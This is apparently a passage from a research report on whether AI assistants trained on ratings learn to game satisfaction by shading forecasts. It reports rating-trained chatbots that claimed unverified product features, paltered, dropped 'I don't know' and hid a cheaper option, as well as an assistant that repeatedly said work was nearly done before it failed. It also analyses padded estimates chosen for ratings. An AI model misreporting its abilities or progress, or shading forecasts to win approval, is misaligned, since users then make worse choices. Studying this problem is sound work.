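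The closest evidence comes from a study in which other people seemed less satisfying by comparison with an AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them regularly discussed personal problems with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging, while a control group had no AI. Those with the flattering AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

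Part of the reason seems to be that participants felt almost as well understood by the flattering AI as by the people in their lives. They rated people 0.56 points higher than the neutral AI on this measure, but only 0.13 points higher than the flattering one. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the fall in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own.

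The effect is on how users judge other people, not the AI. The flattering AI raised the standard for friends and family, whereas Omar's assistant lowered the standard for its own letter. Both depend on a comparison, but the study does not directly support the idea that a worse alternative raises an assistant's ratings. The effect was also small and came from an exploratory measure, and the researchers did not vary the gap in understanding directly, so something else could explain the link. They did check one rival explanation, that flattery makes people blame others in a conflict more. A separate study of 1,099 people found no such increase after a single conversation, though three weeks of conversations might have a different effect.

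### Separating honest statements from strategic ones

Whether a hedge is honest depends on whether the assistant would have said the same thing if no rating followed, and on whether the hedge matches how often the assistant succeeds. The wording alone doesn't show either.

| | Matches the actual success rate | Does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same without a rating** | Honest | Honest mistake |
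| **Different without a rating** | True, but chosen for effect | Strategic |

Suppose the assistant tells Dana that there is an even chance she can use its cover letter, but 85 out of 100 such letters turn out to be usable. Its estimate is too low. If it also says "even chance" when nobody will rate it, it is badly calibrated and needs a better estimate of its own ability. If it says 85 percent when nobody will rate it, it is underpromising. A less obvious case is an assistant that mentions its true error rate only when it will be rated. It says nothing false, but users who aren't asked for a rating never get the warning.

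The forecasting experiments supply the half of the comparison in which no user was going to rate the agents. Astra's time estimates in those experiments were typically 1.4 times the actual time. If its estimates for the same tasks were twice the actual time in conversations that end with a request for a star rating, the difference would be padding. The agents' forecasts of success were too high, which is the opposite of underpromising. Training could explain this if it taught models to sound confident because raters mark down hedged answers.

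When an assistant narrows the task, the success rate has to be measured against what the user first asked for, or Dana's salary comparison counts as a complete success. The second question doesn't apply to a rude letter offered for contrast, or to a remark that nobody should hold software to a solicitor's standard, because neither is a prediction. For those moves, only the first question can separate honest uses from strategic ones.

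The first question can also give the wrong answer. Training on ratings could teach an assistant to hedge in every conversation because hedging had raised its ratings. Its statements would be the same with and without a rating, so the table would class them as honest mistakes even though ratings had caused them. To catch this, researchers would have to compare models trained on ratings with otherwise identical models that were not.

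## Do assistants trained on ratings learn to lower expectations?

Researchers have compared models before and after training on ratings, and found that the training taught them to overpromise. The raters in those experiments judged the conversation before they knew how things had turned out. Ratings given after the outcome is known could instead reward an assistant for forecasting below its real estimate, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

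### When a padded estimate pays

The assistant in the earlier example expects to enter Omar's receipts in ten minutes but tells him forty. Training on his ratings would strengthen this habit only under three conditions. The assistant has to give its estimate before he sees the spreadsheet, or the estimate can't change what he expects. Omar has to rate the job after it is finished, because until then he has only been told that it will take a long time. The contrast effect also has to outweigh assimilation, and this is more likely for a waiting time than for legal advice because he can check a clock.

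For an assistant to learn to lower expectations, the rating must also reinforce the estimate. If Omar rates every message separately, he may give two stars to the message saying the job will take forty minutes and five to the one delivering the spreadsheet. Training would then discourage the estimate, even though it helped earn the five stars. This doesn't happen if he rates the conversation as a whole, or if the estimate and the work arrive in the same message, as with Dana's cover letter.

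Lastly, the model has to pad some estimates during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does now and then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the quantity that training maximises as the average of r − β·log(p/p₀). Here r is the reward for an answer, p is the probability that the model now gives it, p₀ is the probability before training, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. At the maximum, a behaviour that earns an extra reward of Δr becomes more common by this rule:

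odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δr/β)

Suppose an assistant pads one estimate in a thousand before training, and padding adds 0.4 to the reward. Training raises the share of padded estimates to about 5 percent if β = 0.1, and to about 75 percent if β = 0.05. These values are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on β, which users never see. An assistant that never padded estimates before training would not start, whatever the reward.

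The reward model must also be able to detect the gain. In Liang and colleagues' human study, immediate ratings had a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale. With that much noise, reliably detecting a gain of 0.4 takes about 50 rated examples of padding. If the assistant pads one estimate in a thousand, the developer needs ratings for about 50,000 conversations, which a popular assistant could collect quickly.

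### Choosing between two answers

In a side-by-side choice, the user's prior expectation is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. In the earlier model, the difference in satisfaction between answers A and B is:

S(A) − S(B) = (1 − a)(bP + bD)·(Q(A) − Q(B))

The only way for A to win is to be better.

An apology in one answer could still lower expectations for that answer, but seeing the other answer weakens this effect. If Dana compares two equally good cover letters, and one opens by saying that the assistant isn't much of a writer, she can see from the other what the assistant can do. She then has little reason to judge the apologetic one by a lower standard, and the apology may put her off.

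This protection disappears when people compare whole conversations. In the training data for *RLHS*, a simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two shops and chose the one with the more satisfying service. Each chatbot set the expectation for its own shop, so a chatbot that made modest claims could benefit from a good outcome. A company faces the same problem when it gives two versions of an assistant to different groups of users and compares their ratings, because each version shapes the expectations of the people who rate it.

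### An immediate rating rewards optimism

Users often have to rate an assistant's advice before following it. Omar can't yet know whether the landlord will return his deposit, so his rating depends on what he expects to happen, and the assistant has just told him what to expect. A confident forecast raises the rating, and nothing has happened yet that could disappoint him.

Liang and colleagues formalize the problem by defining a "foresight value", the benefit a user expects, averaged over the states of the world the user believes in after the conversation. The assistant's words influence those beliefs, so training can raise the foresight value by making users more optimistic. The "hindsight value" averages the same benefit over states of the world drawn from a separate predictive model. That model does not read the conversation, so the assistant can still influence what the user does but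 not the prediction of what will follow.

The predictions don't have to be very accurate for this to work, because their errors don't depend on what the assistant says. The assistant therefore gains nothing through the prediction by misleading a user.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in an imaginary online shop. The customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, preferably at the lowest price, and chooses among three. The chatbot can see eight features of each item, although the shop sometimes leaves one unspecified. The customer can't see them and has to ask the chatbot. The customer's "true utility" is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price at which the shop offers the required feature, divided by the price paid.

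A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose between the two conversations in each pair. One set of chatbots learned from choices made right after the conversations, and another from choices made after the simulated customer had seen the consequences of the purchase. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small Meta models released in 2023 and 2024.

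These are the results for Llama-2-7B when a reward model guided the training, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes predicted by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes predicted by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, since no purchase can lower utility by more than 1. Nearly all of them were delighted when they rated the service. Using a smaller predictive model reduced the benefit of hindsight, but utility stayed positive.

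Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Immediate training covered only shopping, but it also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of spotting false statements in question answering from 57 to 50 percent. After hindsight training, accuracy was 58 percent.

### What happened with real customers

The human study recruited 200 people online and used ten shopping scenarios and chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half the participants shopped with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with the one trained on hindsight. They could ask about the price and the feature they needed, and the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the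 item, and the return rate was used to measure regret.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF (immediate feedback) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings hardly differed between a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't. With the ordinary chatbot, satisfaction fell by 1.09 points once buyers knew what they had bought, as expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts after an inflated forecast. Immediate ratings carried some information about true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but none that the study could detect for the ordinary one. So immediate ratings may become less informative about a chatbot the more it learns from them.

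Both chatbots were trained on a language model's choices, so the "human feedback" in ordinary RLHF was simulated. Liang and colleagues compared the model with people on ten scenarios. It agreed with the majority preference in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and all ten scenarios came from the same kind of shop. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so a chatbot that discouraged a customer from buying a suitable item would not have been rated lower for it.

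### Confident claims and selective truths

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at how the ordinary training had changed the same models. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. For each shopping scenario, they controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest item's key feature and recorded what it claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent.

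| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the item had the feature, before | After | Said it didn't know, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| The shop doesn't specify | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 |
| The item lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 |

When the shop had not specified the feature, the chatbot usually admitted before training that it didn't know. After training, it did so about one time in ten, and in most other cases it claimed that the item had the feature. The model's internal probabilities for each statement still seemed to hold the information, but its claims followed them less closely. An index of this gap, one minus the strength of the correlation between belief and claim, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

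The training also made four kinds of misleading language more common. "Weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, rose by 26.8 percent, and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8 percent. Empty rhetoric and unverified claims also increased. In a regression, paltering was associated with customer utility 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after it, while weasel words were associated with a small harm before training and no detectable harm after it.

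An AI judge, o3-mini, labelled the language. Human labellers agreed with one another only slightly on a sample, so the categories are blurry, though the judge matched their majority label in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The changes in what the chatbot claimed are better evidence than the changes in style. The results also come from the same trained models as the earlier experiments, so they are not independent of them.

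Training increased vague qualifiers but nearly eliminated "I don't know". The two affect a customer's forecast differently. "This may help improve results in some cases" keeps the customer hopeful without committing the shop to anything, while "the listing doesn't say" takes the hope away. Customers who rate the chat immediately reward the first and punish the second. Someone who counted only hedging words could therefore wrongly conclude that training had made the chatbot more modest.

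### How raters treat doubt

The shopping experiments used simulated raters, but human raters also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then had 1,500 outputs rated by crowdworkers who did not see these instructions. Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. Across all the outputs, perceived assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68.

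The researchers' own error checks suggest that this correlation doesn't arise only because good answers sound confident. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Caution did have a drawback, because the instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and in a separate analysis refusing reduced the quality score more than any other fault did.

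*Relying on the Unreliable*, which covers models from 2023, traces a similar bias to the reward model and its training data. In four public datasets of human preferences, hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Because confident phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, the paper attributes the pattern to people disliking expressions of doubt rather than preferring certainty.

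The reward model trained on these data penalized hedges much more than people had, so a slight preference among people can become a strong one in a reward model. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If two competing answers had the average plain and hedged scores, the preference formula would give the plain one a 99.7 percent chance of being chosen. These scores were for openings such as "I think it's" without an answer attached, so the penalty for hedging in a complete answer may be smaller.

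Later work found that the bias persists. *One Bias After Another* (2026) says that an unbiased reward model should prefer a wrong answer that expresses doubt to one that doesn't. All the reward models it tested preferred the wrong answer that expressed no doubt. They were also 22.6 percent less accurate on average when the correct answer contained a hedge.

The behaviour of recent models is consistent with this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedging was also a poor guide to errors, since 64 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 percent of unhedged ones. When a question left out something essential, such as which person or place it was about, models stated their assumption or noted the gap in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. These results can't show that ratings caused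 the lack of hedging, but they do show that hedging to lower expectations is not the main problem at present.

A reward model that penalizes hedges would not prevent every kind of underpromising. An assistant can say "This will take about forty minutes" or offer to help only with salaries without expressing doubt. If training on ratings does produce underpromising, it will more likely take these forms than "I'm not sure".

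### Hindsight ratings could reward underpromising

Rating the outcome removes the reward for an inflated forecast, but the user still remembers the forecast. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator sees the outcome together with the earlier conversation, so what the assistant said can still set the standard for judging the result. If people compare the result with what the assistant told them to expect, a low forecast should raise the rating.

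The table applies the earlier model to a piece of work of quality 6, with the same weights: 0.1 for each point of expectation, 0.4 for each point of perceived performance and 0.5 for each point of pleasant surprise. Each point of shortfall subtracts 1.0, twice the weight of a point of pleasant surprise. When quality is easy to check, each point the forecast is above 6 therefore lowers satisfaction by 0.9 (1.0 − 0.1), and each point it is below 6 raises satisfaction by 0.4 (0.5 − 0.1). The table assumes that the user believes the forecast. For the immediate rating, the user can judge the work only by the forecast, so perceived performance equals expectation.

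| Forecast | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating, quality easy to check (a = 0) | Hindsight rating, quality harder to check (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 (accurate) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

An assistant trained on the immediate rating would learn to forecast 8, and one trained on the hindsight rating would learn to forecast 4 if users could easily check the quality. With more assimilation, the accurate forecast gets the highest hindsight rating. Hindsight ratings may therefore work as intended for advice that users can't fully judge even afterwards, but may encourage assistants to underpromise when users can see exactly what they got.

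The idea that assistants trained on ratings learn to lower expectations is an inference from expectation-disconfirmation theory, and *RLHS* does not test it. The paper's theory also excludes the effect, because the evaluator in its proof adds up what happened without comparing it with any expectation. Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who sees enough of the outcome will choose almost as a fully informed one would. Their bound on the remaining error is γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ), where N is the number of later steps the evaluator sees and γ discounts the future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and less than 0.05 at N = 50. If an evaluator gave 0.4 extra for a pleasant surprise, that 0.4 would not shrink as N grows.

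The human study shows no sign of underpromising. If the hindsight-trained chatbot had learned to underpromise, people's ratings should have risen when they learned the outcome. The ratings went from 3.69 to 3.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shopping is a poor test of this, though. A customer who must have 8K resolution won't buy a television if the chatbot says it may not have it, and so can't be pleasantly surprised. The outcome was also yes or no, which left little room for a gap between what the chatbot promised and what the customer got. In the human study, the chatbot was not told to make any forecast about its own work.

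Liang and colleagues do report one failure that resembles narrowing a task. A simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, at $950 and $770, and a third dishwasher at $584 whose racks it did not describe. The hindsight-trained Llama-2-7B told the customer that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it, found that it did have adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, but would have been less pleased if the shop had shown the $770 model too. By the paper's own measure, the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1.

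Liang and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator seeing only the item bought. Training can't penalise a chatbot for hiding a better alternative if no rater learns that the alternative exists. This is one example from a small model, and it may have been an ordinary mistake, but the chatbot's answer raised the customer's opinion of the purchase by removing an alternative they could have compared it with.

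A reward based on how a conversation develops might create a similar incentive. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that satisfaction was highest in coherent conversations where the model's replies became more relevant, and dropped sharply when the user's requests stayed consistent but the replies became less relevant. If training rewarded improvement, a weak first reply followed by a good second one could score higher than two good replies. This is also an untested inference, and the patterns don't establish what caused the satisfaction.

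One training method explicitly uses expectation-disconfirmation theory. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to recommend books, games and local businesses. A simulated user with a particular item in mind scored each reply out of 5 for flexibility, coherence and guidance, and explained any disappointment. Another model rewrote the low-scoring replies, and training taught the recommender to prefer the new versions.

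The method improved the recommender's conversations more than its recommendations. The share of its conversations that won a comparison with a rival's rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for books, 0.42 to 0.56 for games and 0.47 to 0.63 for businesses, while its success in finding the right item rose by two points at most. Feng and colleagues tied the expectation to the item the user wanted, which the recommender could not change. It could raise its score only by giving better replies, so their results provide little evidence about assistants that can lower users' expectations.

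### Agents that quote, work and then ask for a rating

The incentive to lower expectations should be strongest for an agent that tells the user how long a job will take or how likely it is to succeed, does the job, and then asks for a rating. The user sees the result within minutes or hours, and a single rating covers both the forecast and the result. The user can also check a time estimate against a clock, which limits assimilation, the tendency to see a result as closer to the forecast than it was.

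Agents' forecasts of running time are inaccurate enough that training would have plenty of room to inflate them. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, forecasts missed the actual running time by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent this uncertain has an honest reason to leave a margin, as the emergency department had, but the same ratings would reward a larger margin.

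These agents' long forecasts don't show that ratings have already taught them to pad their estimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn about time from timestamps in their training data or from assumptions about their own speed, but their experiments can't distinguish between the two. Garikaparthi found a sign of a more ordinary cause. Given 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding one finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice, so it seems to have judged time by how difficult the tasks sounded.

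Ratings could preserve a habit of overestimating how long jobs take, even if they didn't cause it. If an agent says a job will take fifteen minutes and finishes in six, the bad forecast doesn't lower the user's rating of the finished job, so training on those ratings wouldn't correct it. The developer would have to notice the error some other way. The agent could also stretch the work to fill its estimate, since Astra, when asked to work for a set time, typically misses it by a factor of only 1.18.

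Agents currently overestimate their chances of success, so training on hindsight ratings would at first make their forecasts more accurate. A developer who watched only the ratings would then see them keep rising, though more slowly, after the forecasts had become too pessimistic.

Users would find it hard to notice that an agent was understating its chances. If an agent says it has an even chance of fixing a bug and then fixes it, that success doesn't show the user that the real chance was 85 percent. Ten successes in ten such jobs would happen only about once in a thousand times if the forecasts were right, but the user would have to remember all ten forecasts to become suspicious, and most people would just be pleased that the bugs were fixed.

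## What do users lose if they are satisfied by a lower standard?

A user who hears that an agent has an even chance of fixing a bug loses nothing from the low forecast if the agent then fixes it. Another user might hear the same forecast and pay a programmer instead. People use expectations to make choices as well as to judge results, and only those who choose the agent rate it.

### What a low forecast does to a choice

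Suppose an assistant answers a certain kind of question correctly 90 percent of the time. A right answer is worth $100 to the user and a wrong one is worth nothing. A specialist is always right but charges $30. If the assistant states its true success rate, the user expects to gain $90 from the assistant and $70 from the specialist, and picks the assistant. If the assistant claims a rate of 50 percent, the user expects only $50 from it, hires the specialist, and gains $70, which is $20 less than the assistant would have provided on average.

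Users who can't get a specialist ask the assistant anyway, find that it is right far more often than it claimed, and rate it highly. The table uses invented ratings for 100 users, 60 of whom could hire a specialist.

| Stated success rate | Users who ask the assistant | Average rating | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | 100 | 4.2 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 4.6 | 40 × 90 + 60 × 70 = 7,800 |

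The average rating goes up while the users as a group lose 1,200. A company would notice if 60 percent of its customers left, but it would be less likely to notice if customers kept using the assistant for recipes and took their legal questions elsewhere.

The loss depends on how far the forecast is from the truth. Suppose specialists' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100. With a true success rate of 90 percent, a user should hire one only if the price is below 10. A user who believes the rate is 50 percent will hire one at any price below 50. The 40 percent of users who face prices between 10 and 50 therefore hire a specialist needlessly and lose 20 on average, which comes to 8 per user overall. If d is the gap between the true rate and the stated one, written as a fraction, the formula is:

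average loss = 50d²

In this example, users lose an average of only 0.5 each if the claimed rate is 80 percent, so a small understatement does little harm. They lose the same amount if the rate is overstated as 100 percent, because some of them then pass up a cheap specialist they should have hired.

There is experimental evidence that people choose this way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed for each task, and participants either accepted its output or acted on their own. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the system was. The researchers scripted the outputs, and participants could not edit them or ask for another attempt, so the study covers the simplest kind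 of reliance.

Participants also corrected their beliefs slowly, at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. Suppose a user gives the assistant's claim to be right 50 percent of the time the same weight as ten earlier answers, five of them right. If nine of the next ten answers are right, the user should believe the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. A user who corrects half as much believes it is 60 percent and would still pay a specialist 30. A user who goes to the specialist from the start never sees the assistant's answers on that subject, so gets no such correction.

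A low forecast about one subject may also lower users' expectations in others. Biswas and colleagues found that a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. If the same proportion holds for larger gaps, an assistant that understates its grasp of tenancy law by 40 points would lower users' expectations of its cover letters by 12 to 16 points.

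Not everyone would act on the forecast. According to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), workers' reported trust in an agent can differ from their actual reliance on it, because they may think it highly accurate and still keep a task that is personally meaningful or high-stakes. Workers who would keep the task anyway lose nothing when the agent understates its accuracy. Underestimating an AI system can even help. In the model of workplace delegation in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who underestimate the AI's success rate do more of the work by hand, so they miss some gains but also hand over fewer tasks that they should have kept.

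### Tasks not attempted and weak work accepted

The user who pays a specialist at least gets an answer, but others who expect little of an assistant may never ask their question. If Omar had heard that the assistant was bad at law, he might never have learned even the general rule about deposits. This loss is an inference, though it fits the reluctance of Khadpe's participants to try systems described as incompetent.

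Users sometimes lose nothing by not trying a task with AI. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that AI would save them time on simple tasks, but it slowed them down. An assistant that told them so would lower their expectations and help them.

Users who are promised little may also accept weak work. When Dana's assistant offers to compare only the salaries, she has little reason to ask about the pensions. There is no direct evidence of this for AI assistants, but a study of medical care offers indirect evidence. In *Expectations of healthcare quality*, Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019) asked 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries to rate a short description of a clinic visit. In it, a courteous nurse changes a patient's blood-pressure medicine without measuring his blood pressure or asking about his symptoms. Of those who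 answered, 53 percent rated the care good or better. The researchers argue that such low expectations inflate satisfaction ratings and reduce the pressure on health systems to improve.

However, the study used the rating itself as the measure of low expectations, so it can't show that expectations caused the rating. People who said they were in excellent health had about five times the odds of giving a good rating as people in poor health. That difference may partly reflect a habit of answering cheerfully.

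A later survey, *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026), found much less tolerance of bad care. It used a different description of that care and nationally representative samples of adults. Only about 8 percent of the 18,312 respondents rated the poor care good or better. Another 8.5 percent called it fair, which the researchers also counted as a sign of low expectations. The share rating the care fair or better ranged from 6.3 percent in the United Kingdom to 41.1 percent in South Korea, so low expectations are not confined to poor countries.

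Both surveys found that people with less schooling were more likely to accept the bad care. In the earlier one, the odds of accepting it were 2.2 times as high for people with no formal schooling as for university graduates. Something similar could happen with assistants, since users who know least about what a system can do have the least reason to doubt its description of itself. Biswas and colleagues also found that people who knew less about AI started with lower estimates of its accuracy, so a low forecast may deter more of them from using it. However, Morabito and colleagues found that the effect of a model's description did not differ significantly with how often people used chatbots. The claim that underpromising hurts inexperienced users most is therefore plausible but untested.

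Developers lose information too. If users can easily check quality, the weights used earlier give an accurate assistant of quality 6 a satisfaction score of 3.0. A version of quality 5.2 that persuades users to expect 4 gets 3.08. A company that compared the two versions by their ratings would release the worse one and record an improvement.

Asking users how much the assistant helped them would not reliably expose the mistake. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers predicted that AI tools would speed them up by 24 percent. Afterwards they still believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower.

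### The case for cautious forecasts

Disappointment is a harm in itself. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen argues against judging how well people live by how satisfied they are, but he accepts that frustration and a sense of failure can reduce well-being. The emergency patients who heard padded estimates were happier, although the estimates did not shorten the queue. If a patient would have stayed anyway and had no plans that depended on the time, it is hard to say what the patient lost because of the padding.

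A cautious forecast also protects people who have to plan around it. In the interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Rhonda, an American business owner, described asking a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It promised it would and said several times that the work was nearly finished, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. A warning at the start, even an exaggerated one, would have given her a reason to prepare a substitute.

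Suppose the presentation was worth 100 to her and making it herself would have cost her 30, the same as the specialist. If the chatbot's real chance of success was 60 percent, she should have made it herself. If the chatbot had claimed 50 percent, she would have made the right choice, but a claim of 90 percent would have left her 10 worse off on average. The agents Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success, so an agent that lowers its own estimate may well be more accurate.

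That last argument supports accuracy, because an agent that corrects for its past overestimates is giving its real estimate, while a forecast lowered to improve the rating is below that estimate.

An accurate forecast also lets Rhonda choose her own safety margin. With investors waiting, she might accept only a 1 percent chance of failure. A shaded forecast already includes a margin, chosen to produce the best ratings. In the earlier example, the outcome would fall short of that forecast one time in five, which is far too risky for Rhonda and needlessly cautious for someone who only wants a rough draft.

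One weakness of this answer is that people may not take a stated probability at face value. If users hear "90 percent" as a guarantee, an assistant that says "80 percent" when the true figure is 90 might leave them with a more accurate belief than one that tells the truth. The lower figure may also raise their rating of the assistant.

A success rate describes a group of tasks, and the same request can belong to several groups. An assistant might succeed with 90 percent of cover letters but only 70 percent of letters for senior jobs in law. Both figures apply to Dana's request if she is applying for such a job. An assistant could learn to quote whichever figure gets the better rating, without saying anything false.

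The argument from bad choices doesn't apply when nobody has a choice to make. A patient with nowhere else to go may gain from a padded estimate and lose nothing. Someone who objects to padding in that case has to argue that misleading people is wrong in itself, or that patients will trust the next estimate less. The hospital could avoid the problem by saying that 70 percent of similar patients see a doctor within two hours, which gives the same figure without misleading anyone. But that might please patients less than being told "two hours" and then being seen sooner.

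### Contentment that comes from expecting little

On some views of well-being, a satisfied user has lost nothing that matters. One family of these views holds that people's lives go well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have well-being, quotes two philosophers who call this the dominant account among economists and philosophers. It also discusses an imagined man, Stoicus, who is satisfied with very little.

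Desire theories of well-being support lowering a user's expectations only if she also comes to want less. Suppose Dana wants a letter that gets her an interview. Telling her to expect a poor letter changes her prediction but not her desire, so if the letter fails, her desire is frustrated even if she gave the letter five stars.

Philosophers call a desire that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. Jon Elster discussed these preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference can't justify keeping them from him.

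LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people reject what they can't have, without being aware of it, to escape the discomfort of an unreachable desire. This doesn't describe a user who believes an assistant's low forecast, because that user's low expectation came from the assistant, which stands to gain the user's approval. The resemblance is closer for a user who has grown used to thin answers over months and no longer wants better ones.

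Sen describes a person who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. He asks whether anyone can believe that such a person is doing well "just because he is happy and satisfied". Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only thing of value. He also distinguishes being satisfied from valuing something, since people can still value what they have learned to live happily without. In the same way, a user can be content with a partial answer and still think a full one worth having, but a star rating records only the contentment.

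People's satisfaction with their health can differ widely from their actual health. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, surveys in India find that wealthier people tend to report more illness than poorer people, although life expectancy and death rates indicate that the poor are less healthy. Sen (2002) warned in *Health*, a medical journal editorial, that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading.

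Dissatisfaction can also rise while conditions improve. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished and apparently felt no anger about their situation. After a government awareness programme, they kept flies off their food and washed more often, but they also protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, so a satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a failure.

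Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for policy. On that view, the women did not need clean water because they had not demanded it. The other, Platonism, ignores what people want altogether, and so disregards their experience. She takes seriously the objection that outsiders should not tell women what to want. Part of her reply is that the women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

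Defenders of adaptive preferences answer that adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. On one version of this defence, a preference is rational if the person endorses it on reflection, however it arose. Others deny that deprived people prefer their conditions at all. They say that Nussbaum's women would have chosen clean water had they known it was available, and that they needed information about their options rather than different desires. People with few options are also usually better off getting what they have settled for than not getting it. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people tended to see such attitudes as rational and free. This doesn't show that they are right, but it suggests that calling these preferences defective isn't simply common sense.

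An assistant's thin answer is trivial compared with hunger or violence, but the logical problem is the same because reported satisfaction can't show whether a person has enough or has stopped expecting more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that aim to satisfy the preferences people express. That standard alone can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

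Critics and defenders largely agree that a forecast deliberately shaded downward is objectionable. Critics object that it makes users content by lowering their hopes. It also does badly on the defenders' own tests, because it withholds information about the options, and few users would endorse their modest hopes after learning that the assistant had lowered them to get a better rating.

A defender and a critic would disagree about users who know the facts and have settled for less. In the same set of interviews as Rhonda's, an American medical student frustrated by a chatbot's investment advice excused it by saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." If he knows how often it is wrong and finds it useful anyway, a defender would say that he has judged it sensibly. A critic would ask whether he still thinks that a product people consult about their savings ought to be reliable.

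## How can lowered expectations be detected and the incentive removed?

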